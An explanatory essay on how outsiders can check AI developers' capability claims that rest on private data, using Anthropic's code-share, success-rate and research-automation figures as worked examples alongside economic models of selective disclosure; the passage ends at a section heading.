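# Verifying AI Capability Claims That Rest on Developers' Private Data

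## What these claims are and what checking them involves

A private-data claim is a public statement about an AI system's capability that rests on evidence only the developer can see. Developers make such claims because public benchmarks, the standard tests anyone can run on a released model, leave out much of what people now want to know, including how AI changes work at the companies that build it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a typical claim of this kind in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code, its programming tool, in February 2025.

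An outsider can do little to test the 80% figure. The codebase is private, so nobody outside the company can count the lines, see how many are marked as Claude's or find out what the count left out. According to a brief footnote, the figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude, and its attribution system has gaps. To have good reason to believe the figure, an outsider would need the counting rules and either the merge records or the word of a trustworthy person who has examined them. Any further conclusion, such as that AI is speeding up AI research, would also require an argument connecting lines of code to research.

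### Where the figures come from

Private-data claims often rest on telemetry, the data that a product or internal tool collects automatically as people use it. Examples include merge records and logs of what users asked a chatbot to do. Other claims rest on an internal evaluation, a test that the developer designs and runs itself, often with unpublished tasks or unreleased models.

Either sort of evidence may depend on a model judge, an AI model that labels or scores conversations, tasks or code in place of a person. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, with a Claude model judging success. The developer's choice of cases matters as much as the judge. In another test, a Claude judge compared the next step a model proposed with the step a human researcher had taken. It preferred the best model's step 64% of the time across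 129 moments where the human had gone off course, but preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time across 127 moments where the human's step was already strong.

Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, people produce with AI than they would without it. These two measures can differ. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, asked people about their own work, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of what they produced.

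### Three families of claim

Some private-data claims describe how people use a product. Anthropic, for example, reports studying about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to see whether users without coding experience could direct the tool through complex work. Such data are good evidence of what people attempt, but weaker evidence of how well the attempts turn out, because the company seldom sees what happens to the work after the session.

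Other claims report how well a model does on unpublished tests. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. An outsider without that code can therefore follow the trend but can't tell how impressive a 52-fold speedup is.

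The remaining family of claims concerns how much AI speeds up the developer's own work. It includes the 80% figure and Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The technology site Engadget reported the latter in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). These claims are probably the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun a company's year without AI, whereas an outsider with access to a model can at least give it a test similar to the developer's.

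### The five checks

Whatever the family, a full check of a private-data claim has to settle five things:

1. whether the records are authentic;
2. whether they are complete;
3. whether the developer computed the figure as stated;
4. whether the figure measures the capability named;
5. whether the conclusion follows.

For the 80% claim, authenticity means that the merges took place as recorded and that Claude wrote the lines attributed to it. One log is weak evidence by itself, but a second log from a different system can expose a problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm which states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The mail gateway recorded one delivery, but the authorization server has no matching approval. An auditor of code could similarly match merged lines against the Claude sessions that supposedly produced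 them.

Completeness depends on which code the company counts. Anthropic's leaders had put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only production code. In January 2026 a company spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%, and the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny put his own share at 100%, Fortune (2026) reported. These figures can all be true, and outsiders have struggled with this ambiguity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and the press later reported him as saying that this was now true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this, but could offer its conclusion only as a "current understanding".

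Checking the computation means redoing the division. Suppose 100 lines enter production: 80 are marked as Claude's, 10 come from tools that generate code automatically, and people typed the other 10. Claude's share is 80% if the total includes the generated lines and 89% if it doesn't. Anthropic included them, which lowers its figure, and disclosed this. The same article also reports that engineers ship eight times as much code as before, but the baseline is 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 alone in the body. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025, so the two baselines should give different multiples, and one of them is probably a mistake.

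### Lines of code and research progress

Even if an auditor confirms the records, the coverage and the arithmetic, the 80% could still mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of research progress. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which are abstract and can't be. A share of merged lines is a criterion, while research progress is much closer to a construct, so inferring progress from the share requires separate evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in driverless cars. Companies testing such cars in California had to report disengagements, the occasions when the automated system gave up control. Accurate counts could still fail to rank the companies on safety, because each company chose its own routes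 and conditions.

A share also doesn't measure volume. Claude's share would be 80% if it took over four-fifths of the typing and total output stayed flat. It would also be 80% if people wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, but output would then have grown fivefold. The eightfold rise in code per engineer is therefore more informative, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

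How large an overstatement? Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, worked it through with a standard economic model. The model treats research output as coding multiplied by everything else a researcher does, with each part weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If code output grows by a factor M, the other work stays constant and coding used to take a share β of the time, then

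uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily coding can substitute for other work. It is more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people found reasonable. At β = 0.3, the same formula gives 1.9.

The eightfold figure may include padding. By Kwa's very rough estimate, programmers in an early 2025 METR trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the estimated uplift to between about 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Staff may also ask AI for code that is barely worth having, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa still thinks uplift above 2 is likely, with a central guess of about 2.5.

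A company's progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up research and development as a whole by less than that. Under one weighting of the two that Kwa considers, the overall speedup is 1.77. An eightfold increase in code would then correspond to a little under twice the progress, but this estimate depends on several assumptions that a reasonable person could change.

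METR later reached a similar figure using a different method, with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. In informal polls that month, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of about 12 times for the speedup in their own work.

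An argument's conclusion may not follow even when every number in it is sound. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with sample size and framing, and in METR's view its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Reproducing, verifying and evaluating

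"Checking" a claim can mean different things. One is reproducing the result, which means repeating the developer's procedure to see whether it gives the same number. If an auditor ran Anthropic's attribution program over the codebase and also got 80%, that would confirm the arithmetic, but any fault in the program's rules would affect the auditor's result too.

Verifying a statement means confirming whether a specific claim is true, which is how Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word. It requires criteria as well as evidence, and a statement can be accurate and still leave something out. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had the private version.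 There, as Brinsa recounts, the central estimate sat just below two, and METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". (Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on the company's word.)

In an independent evaluation, evaluators measure a system with their own tests instead of relying on the developer's number. METR does this for public models, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A major advantage of this approach is that it needs no private records. But evaluators can test only the models they can run, and developers may keep some systems for internal use. Also, no test score could establish that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code.

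### Who relies on these claims

Investors are one audience for these claims. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, presents the 80% and eightfold figures as the strongest internal validation of the company's coding product. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, used a newer figure of 90% in its headline. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

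Stanford HAI warns that questionable readings of test results already influence policymakers' decisions about regulation, funding and deployment. Business customers and insurers have to judge systems they can't inspect. Developers want to know whether their competitors are cutting corners, a concern OpenAI raised in summarizing an earlier report on verifiable claims. Economists who study AI's effect on jobs would like access to the usage data because they have no comparable records. Most of the public hears the figures second-hand. The Decoder, a technology news site, put Claude's share of the code above 90% in its headline but gave the measured figure, more than 80%, in the article.

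### Why developers withhold the data

Developers have good reasons for much of this secrecy. Conversations and coding sessions contain users' personal and commercial information, and a company that published them would betray those users. Internal records can also hold trade secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Publishing technical details can also create security risks. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and that attackers could use other technical details to break a system's safeguards. Developers also need to keep unpublished test questions private,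 because later models may train on them, which would make the test useless.

These reasons don't justify everything developers sometimes withhold. Privacy doesn't justify withholding the rule a company uses to count a line of code as Claude's, and last year's total of merged lines seems unlikely to help a rival much. Cases are harder when the sensitive records are also the only good evidence. Waymo, the driverless-car company, could compare its crash rate over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers because it held the mileage records, and public crash databases could not have supported the comparison. Lin and colleagues accept that operators often have to be involved in such work, and ask in return for open definitions and methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

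## How developers turn internal records into capability figures

To turn private logs into a published percentage, a developer has to decide which records to include, how to label them, what counts as success and what denominator to use. Outsiders can sometimes read the rules for these decisions, but they rarely see the records the rules were applied to. Anthropic has described how it produces its usage reports, its workplace figures and an index of research automation. In each case, reasonable people could have made different choices and published quite different numbers.

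### From conversations to categories

Anthropic uses Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a way to find patterns across millions of conversations without having people read them. The system starts from a random sample. Anthropic either samples conversations directly, giving each the same chance of selection, or samples Claude's replies and keeps one copy of each conversation they came from. The second method favours long conversations because they contain more replies.

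Sampling conversations and sampling replies can give very different shares. Suppose that out of every 100 conversations, 90 are quick questions with two replies each and 10 are coding sessions with 20 replies each. Coding would make up 10% of a sample of conversations but about 53% of a sample of replies, because 200 of the 380 replies come from coding sessions (assuming few conversations are sampled more than once). Anthropic sampled a million conversations from October 2024 for its overall picture of usage but sampled replies when it compared languages, so shares from the two analyses are not directly comparable.

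Both analyses cover only free and Pro accounts. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, so the results provide little evidence about people who use Claude through an employer's account.

Next, a small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names and other proper nouns. Later steps group the conversations using only these answers. If the model describes a request for help with a statistics assignment as "data analysis", nothing in the later steps will show that a student was asking.

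Clio then converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called k-means divides the answers into k groups, putting each answer in the group whose centre is nearest. The analyst chooses k, and a higher value gives narrower groups. Anthropic doesn't publish the values of k it uses, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

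A larger Claude model names each group after reading 50 answers from inside it and 50 similar answers from outside. Claude also sorts the groups into broader categories, and its instructions require it to choose a single category even when several would fit. One resulting category, web and mobile application development, accounted for more than 10% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts for these steps, so an outsider can run the same procedure on public chats but can't check how Claude separated categories such as coding and education in Anthropic's own data.

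To protect users, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from the system, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. A model then removes groups whose descriptions still contain private details. These protections are sensible, but they also hide rare uses, which may be the best evidence of the limits of what a model can do. They can also change the percentages. If Clio drops 200 of 1,000 conversations, a category that keeps all 80 of its conversations rises from 8% of the total to 10%.

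Tamkin and colleagues tested how accurately Clio sorts chats by running it on 19,476 artificial ones whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested. This is good evidence that the method works on chats with a clear topic. But the researchers had generated each chat from a category, and real conversations often cover several. Even in the artificial data, Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

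Anthropic could show how much its choices affect the results by repeating the analysis with different settings. This would be cheap, since Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

### From categories to work, success and time saved

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work, adds several steps, matching conversations to work tasks and tasks to the occupations that typically perform them. The usual task list is O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks they involve. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, criticizes O\*NET's descriptions as too vague for AI research. For computer research scientists, the first listed task is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything a programmer does. When a model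 matches conversations to descriptions this vague, the results depend heavily on its judgment.

The match also identifies the kind of task, not the occupation of the person doing it, so the share of sessions matched to management tasks is not the share of users who are managers. In 2026 Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' usage records. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things, such as writing or coding.

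The dates a sample covers also affect the figures. Earlier editions of the Index used seven-day samples, while the 2026 edition with the survey draws on conversations from every day. Personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample includes a weekend but could still fall in an unusual week.

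None of this shows whether Claude did the work well. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), introduced new measures, including one for task success. Anthropic produced them by asking Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts from November 2025. Claude sees only the transcript when it judges success, so it may well count an answer as a success even if the user discovers a bug in it the next day.

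Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as the time a person would need for the task rises. An average success rate therefore depends on which tasks people bring. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of short tasks and 50% of long ones. If short tasks make up four-fifths of the total, the average is 74%. If users grow more ambitious and half their tasks are long, the average drops to 65%, even though the model is as good as before. Users also tend to stop bringing tasks that Claude handles badly, which would raise the average.

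Less evidence supports the estimate of time saved. According to a passage from the report quoted by UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, Anthropic has Claude estimate how long the task would take a person alone and how long it takes the person and AI together. If Claude estimates three hours alone and 15 minutes with AI, the speedup is twelvefold. If the person would actually have needed two hours alone, it is eightfold. Nobody can tell from the logs which is right, because the person didn't do the task without AI. The time spent with AI is easier to observe, but a transcript doesn't show how long the user spent checking the answer afterwards.

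Anthropic then combines some of these measures to estimate how much of an occupation Claude can perform. It weights the tasks that Claude covers by its success rate and by each task's importance to the job. Take a job with two tasks, both of which people bring to Claude. One makes up 60% of the job and Claude succeeds at it 90% of the time. The other makes up 40% and Claude succeeds half the time. The result is

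0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

or 74% of the job. If the judge was too generous by ten percentage points on both tasks, the true figure would be 64%. For a related measure covering whole fields, such as office work, Anthropic averages tasks within each occupation by the time they take and then averages occupations by the number of people employed in them. Errors in the early steps carry through to the final figure, where they are much harder to notice.

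In a rough comparison, survey respondents reported that AI could do more of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. Anthropic says this is because not everyone does every task in an occupation and because the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. The usage data may also miss some of what AI can do, and respondents may overestimate it.

### Figures from the developer's own workplace

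*When AI builds itself* draws on merge records, logged sessions and a staff poll. Its figure of 80% for code written by Claude in May comes from the merge records. When the share is this high, a small rise can mean a large change in Claude's output relative to all other sources. At 80%, Claude writes four lines for every line from another source, and at 90% it writes nine. The press reported a figure of 90% around the October 2026 securities filing. If that figure covers the same production code as the 80%, Claude's relative output has more than doubled. If it also counts scripts and experimental code, as the company leaders' earlier figure did, there may have been little or no change.

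Besides its inconsistent baseline, the eightfold rise in code per engineer has a similar ambiguity. Anthropic describes the rise as applying to engineers "on average" in the introduction and to "the typical engineer" later, but these can differ. If nine engineers in a team of ten write four times as much code as before and the tenth writes 44 times as much, the average increase is eightfold and the typical increase is fourfold, assuming they all started from the same level. A few engineers running many AI agents at once could produce such a gap.

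Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier study, Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances, which staff said they would typically have put off. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may be valuable, but counting them as four years saved would be a mistake, because the company probably wouldn't have spent four years on them.

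Anthropic's staff poll addresses this problem in its wording. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate such gains. Recruitment can also affect the results. For the earlier study, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers it had reached through internal channels and direct contact, and keen users may be more likely to respond.

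People who accept the fourfold figure still disagree about what it implies. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress in this way would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough, if uplift means that people do their work that many times faster. Much of the disagreement depends on what respondents meant by producing four times as much, which readers can't tell from the number alone.

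### One figure from log to headline

Anthropic made several choices in calculating Claude Code's 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which had risen by 50 percentage points in six months. It took its logs of staff sessions, sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and had a Claude model judge each one. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

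Suppose the log holds 100 sessions at the most open-ended level. Claude clearly succeeds in 76, succeeds after corrections in 10 and fails in 8. In the other 6, the engineer stops partway and the outcome is unclear. All of these numbers are invented except the 76%. The table changes one choice at a time.

| What changes | Rule | Successes | Sessions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only clear successes without corrections count | 76 | 100 | 76% |
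| Denominator | Leave out the 6 unclear sessions | 76 | 94 | 81% |
| Definition of success | Also count the 10 corrected sessions | 86 | 100 | 86% |
| Filter | Move 20 easier sessions, 19 of them successes, to a lower level | 57 | 80 | 71% |
| Judge | Use a stricter judge that rejects a tenth of the successes | 68 | 100 | 68% |

Combining the two choices that raise the rate gives 91%. Combining the two that lower it gives 64%. Anthropic's rule about corrections is one of the stricter options, which counts in its favour. An outsider can see that from the published definition, but can't see which sessions ended up in the open-ended group or how often the judge was wrong. (Statistical methods can correct for a judge's errors, provided that people have checked a sample of its decisions.)

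The 50-point rise is harder to dismiss than the level, because a lenient judge would tend to inflate both the earlier and later rates. Leniency alone wouldn't produce such a large increase, but a change in the tasks could. Anthropic warns that changing workloads can cause short-term fluctuations, and staff may also have learned which open-ended problems Claude handles well. Anthropic also reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the most complex tasks. This gives the rise some support, but it comes from the same workplace, so the same change in tasks could affect both measures.

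### Judging the next step in research

The test used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Each model saw only the work up to the point where the researcher took a detour, then proposed a next step. A Claude judge, which could see how the session had turned out, compared that step with the researcher's. It preferred the step from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time and the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time.

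Choosing moments where the person had gone wrong favours the model, and Anthropic cautions that this "isn't a like-for-like comparison" of human and model judgment. The judge's hindsight probably adds to the effect, because the judge could see that the researcher's step failed but could only predict the outcome of the model's step, which nobody tried. Where the researcher's step was strong, hindsight would have favoured the researcher instead, which may help explain why the models won only about 20% of those comparisons.

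Neither rate measures how often the model would choose better in ordinary work. If a tenth of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the combined rate would be about 24%; if half were detours, it would be 42%. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more useful because both models were tested on the same moments and assessed by the same kind of judge.

### The research automation index

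Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers all AI research and development, not just code, and states that Claude "leads" 26% of this work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

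The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The important line for the headline figure lies between levels 3 and 4:

- At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close human direction, while the person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
- At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

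Epoch AI developed this scale for a list of just over 60 research tasks, which it offered as a first attempt for others to improve. It rated the tasks by its own judgment and calls the ratings "quite subjective".

Anthropic's headline figure for August 2026 depends on which level of autonomy is counted. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the measured work, led about 26% of it, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. The 26% headline also depends on how much correction amounts to "close direction", and a person who rated the same tasks might disagree with Claude about that. If that person moved a fifth of the level 4 work down to level 3, the headline would fall to 21%. If they instead moved a tenth of the level 3 work up to level 4, it would rise to about 32%.

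Where the line is drawn also affects how fast progress appears. The share of work that Claude leads was below 1% in February, so it grew more than 26-fold in six months. But a task that moves from just below the line to just above it counts the same as one that Claude suddenly learned to do. If a quarter of the work moved from level 3 to level 4 and nothing else changed, the share led by Claude would rise by 25 percentage points, but the average rating would rise by only a quarter of a point. It would be useful to publish the average alongside the share.

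The figure also depends on how the index weights its categories. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and those 98 might take up half of the researchers' time or a tenth of it. With equal weights, the figure would also depend on how the company divides up the work. If Claude led 26 of 100 categories, splitting five of those 26 into three narrower ones each would raise its share to 36 of 110, or 33%, without any change in the work. Weighting by working time would avoid this problem, but time is a poor guide to importance in research, where a quick decision about which experiment to run can matter more than a week of running it.

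Internal records may capture some kinds of work better than others. Running an experiment produces logs and messages, while thinking about what to try next may leave no record. If AI does more of the running than the thinking, a sample of written records will overstate its role. More access would help, but it might not settle how large that role is. METR, which assessed Anthropic's research from the inside in October 2026, found that much of the evidence it saw and could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

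The company drew its tasks from July's records, which also complicates the comparison with February. By July, staff may have shifted toward work that Claude had made easier. Rating February against July's tasks would show how far Claude had taken over the work people were doing in July. If February were rated against its own tasks instead, the comparison would show how the company's actual work had changed, but would mix the effect of better AI with that of a different set of jobs. An outsider would want to see both results before treating the rise to 26% as a measure of Claude's improvement.

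## Why developers report selectively

A developer that can calculate a figure in several ways can also choose whether to publish it. Selective reporting means publishing the results, measures or periods that suit the publisher and leaving out others. It requires no false statement, so an auditor who confirmed every published number could still miss it. Economists have studied selective reporting since the early 1980s, mostly in sellers and buyers, and one of their first results was that it shouldn't work.

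### Why silence should give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can say as little as he likes. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. His best option is therefore to give the exact number.

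Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process in which the group of developers who stay silent keeps losing its best members. Suppose AI systems vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only developers above 0.9 publish their results. The silent developers average 0.45, so one at 0.6 would look better by publishing. Once everyone above 0.45 has published, the silent average drops to 0.225, which gives more developers a reason to publish. This continues until every developer except the very worst has something to gain by publishing.

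Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always disclose everything, so his product never gets a lower estimate than it would under full disclosure. Because rational buyers' estimates have to be right on average, no product can get a higher estimate either.

The result depends on several assumptions, and most of them fail at least partly for AI developers:

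- The firm can't lie. Grossman assumes that buyers can check every statement after the sale at no cost, which outsiders can't do with a private-data claim.
- Disclosure is free. Developers have real privacy, security and commercial costs.
- Outsiders know that the firm has the evidence. This holds for merge records, which any large software company keeps, but often fails for internal evaluations, which a developer can run without telling anyone.
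- Outsiders can tell when the firm has left something out. Milgrom's buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and nobody can do that for an AI company from outside.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. In experiments, many people don't.
- The firm always wants outsiders to think more highly of its product, and they respond to every small change in what they believe. AI developers sometimes gain by appearing less capable, and regulators often act only at a threshold.

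Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's findings, and showed that the salesman will report the best ones. If a developer has ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best three average about 0.82, while all ten average 0.5. A reader who knows that there were ten results can correct for this. A reader who doesn't know might take the three for the whole set. (The same problem arises on public leaderboards when a developer privately tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score.)

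### When outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as a profit forecast, even when disclosing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has anything to disclose, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and look like a firm with no news.

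A simple case shows how much this matters. Quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, and a firm has evidence of its quality with probability q. A firm with evidence either publishes it truthfully or says nothing. A firm without evidence says nothing and cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders value each firm at its expected quality.

The firm will publish results above some threshold t. At the threshold it does equally well either way, so outsiders must value a silent firm at exactly t. Silent firms come from two groups: a fraction 1 − q of all firms have no evidence and average ½, while a fraction qt have evidence below t and average t/2. Setting the average of the combined group equal to t gives

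t = [(1 − q)·½ + qt·(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + qt]

which rearranges to

q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The table gives the solution for three values of q.

| Chance that a firm holds evidence (q) | Firm stays silent below (t) | Share of all firms hiding a result | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

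When q, the probability that a firm has evidence, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a firm with evidence hides it 24% of the time instead of 41%, and readers have much better reason to treat silence as bad news. The share of all firms that hide something hardly changes, because more firms have something to hide. If an auditor confirms that a particular developer holds a particular result, q becomes 1 for that result, and the threshold below which the developer would hide it falls to zero. An auditor can therefore weaken concealment by proving which records exist, without revealing what they contain. A dated list of the evaluations a company has run would be a good start, and would usually reveal much less than the results.

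Honest developers could benefit too. At q = 0.5, outsiders value a firm with no evidence at 0.41, although such firms average 0.5. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes the related point that buyers shouldn't assume the worst of every silent seller, because some have no information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several such models and reports that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove a lack of it. A company that had never run a test would therefore have some reason to prove it, if it could.

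### When publishing is costly

Firms may also stay silent when everyone knows they have the evidence. In a model by Verrecchia (1983), publishing costs the firm an amount c, which might be the price of an audit or the value of what rivals learn. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives a version in which the firm publishes results above a threshold T, where

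T − c = the average quality of firms below T

With quality uniform between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes. In this example, halving the cost of disclosure halves the range of results firms hide, which is a good reason to look for ways to check a figure without exposing the data behind it.

Smith suggests using the cost model when managers clearly have the information and Dye's model when outsiders can't tell whether they do. Both are needed to explain what AI developers disclose. If Anthropic stopped publishing the share of its code that Claude writes, nobody would think it had lost the ability to measure that share, so the question would be what publishing it would cost the company. If Anthropic said nothing about a new internal evaluation, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had run one.

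How much disclosure hurts a developer also depends on what rivals could do with the information. Smith explains that good news about a whole market, such as strong demand for a type of product, encourages competitors to produce more. Good news about one firm's own technology can lead them to produce less, which gives the firm a second reason to publish. For example, a claim that a model made some training code run 52 times faster may impress customers and discourage rivals without showing rivals how to copy the speedup. Publishing the methods would help rivals much more. This may partly explain why developers often publish a headline number but withhold the details needed to check it.

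Outsiders also can't easily judge the size of these costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two models by treating the cost as a random amount that only the firm knows precisely. In its model, lower costs generally lead to more disclosure, but when costs are low or quality is very uncertain, greater uncertainty about the costs makes disclosure less likely. A developer that cites confidentiality can benefit from this uncertainty, because readers can't tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing result. A trusted outsider could reduce the uncertainty by confirming which withheld items are sensitive.

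### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose what to disclose to a receiver, who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

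A firm can benefit from withholding poor results even if only a minority of readers fail to treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose that everyone knows the firm has evidence and publishing is free, but half of readers assume that a silent firm's result is average, at 0.5. The other half correctly work out the average result among silent firms. If the firm cares about readers' average opinion, it will stay silent when its result is below ⅓. If only a fifth of readers assume that silent firms are average, it will stay silent when its result is below about 0.17. A list of unpublished evaluations will therefore help less if nobody draws readers' attention to the gaps.

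Professional investors may be more sceptical than people in an experiment. But people seem to learn scepticism from feedback, and readers of AI capability claims get very little feedback because a company's unpublished figures seldom come out later.

A developer may also leave out a result for reasons other than a poor score. PitchBook (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. A company might drop a test because it thinks the test is no longer useful, although a reader applying the unravelling result strictly would take the omission as a sign of weakness. Outsiders can run SWE-bench Verified themselves to see how a model scores, but they can't do this with an internal evaluation, so they have to guess what its omission means.

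### Reasons to overstate and to understate

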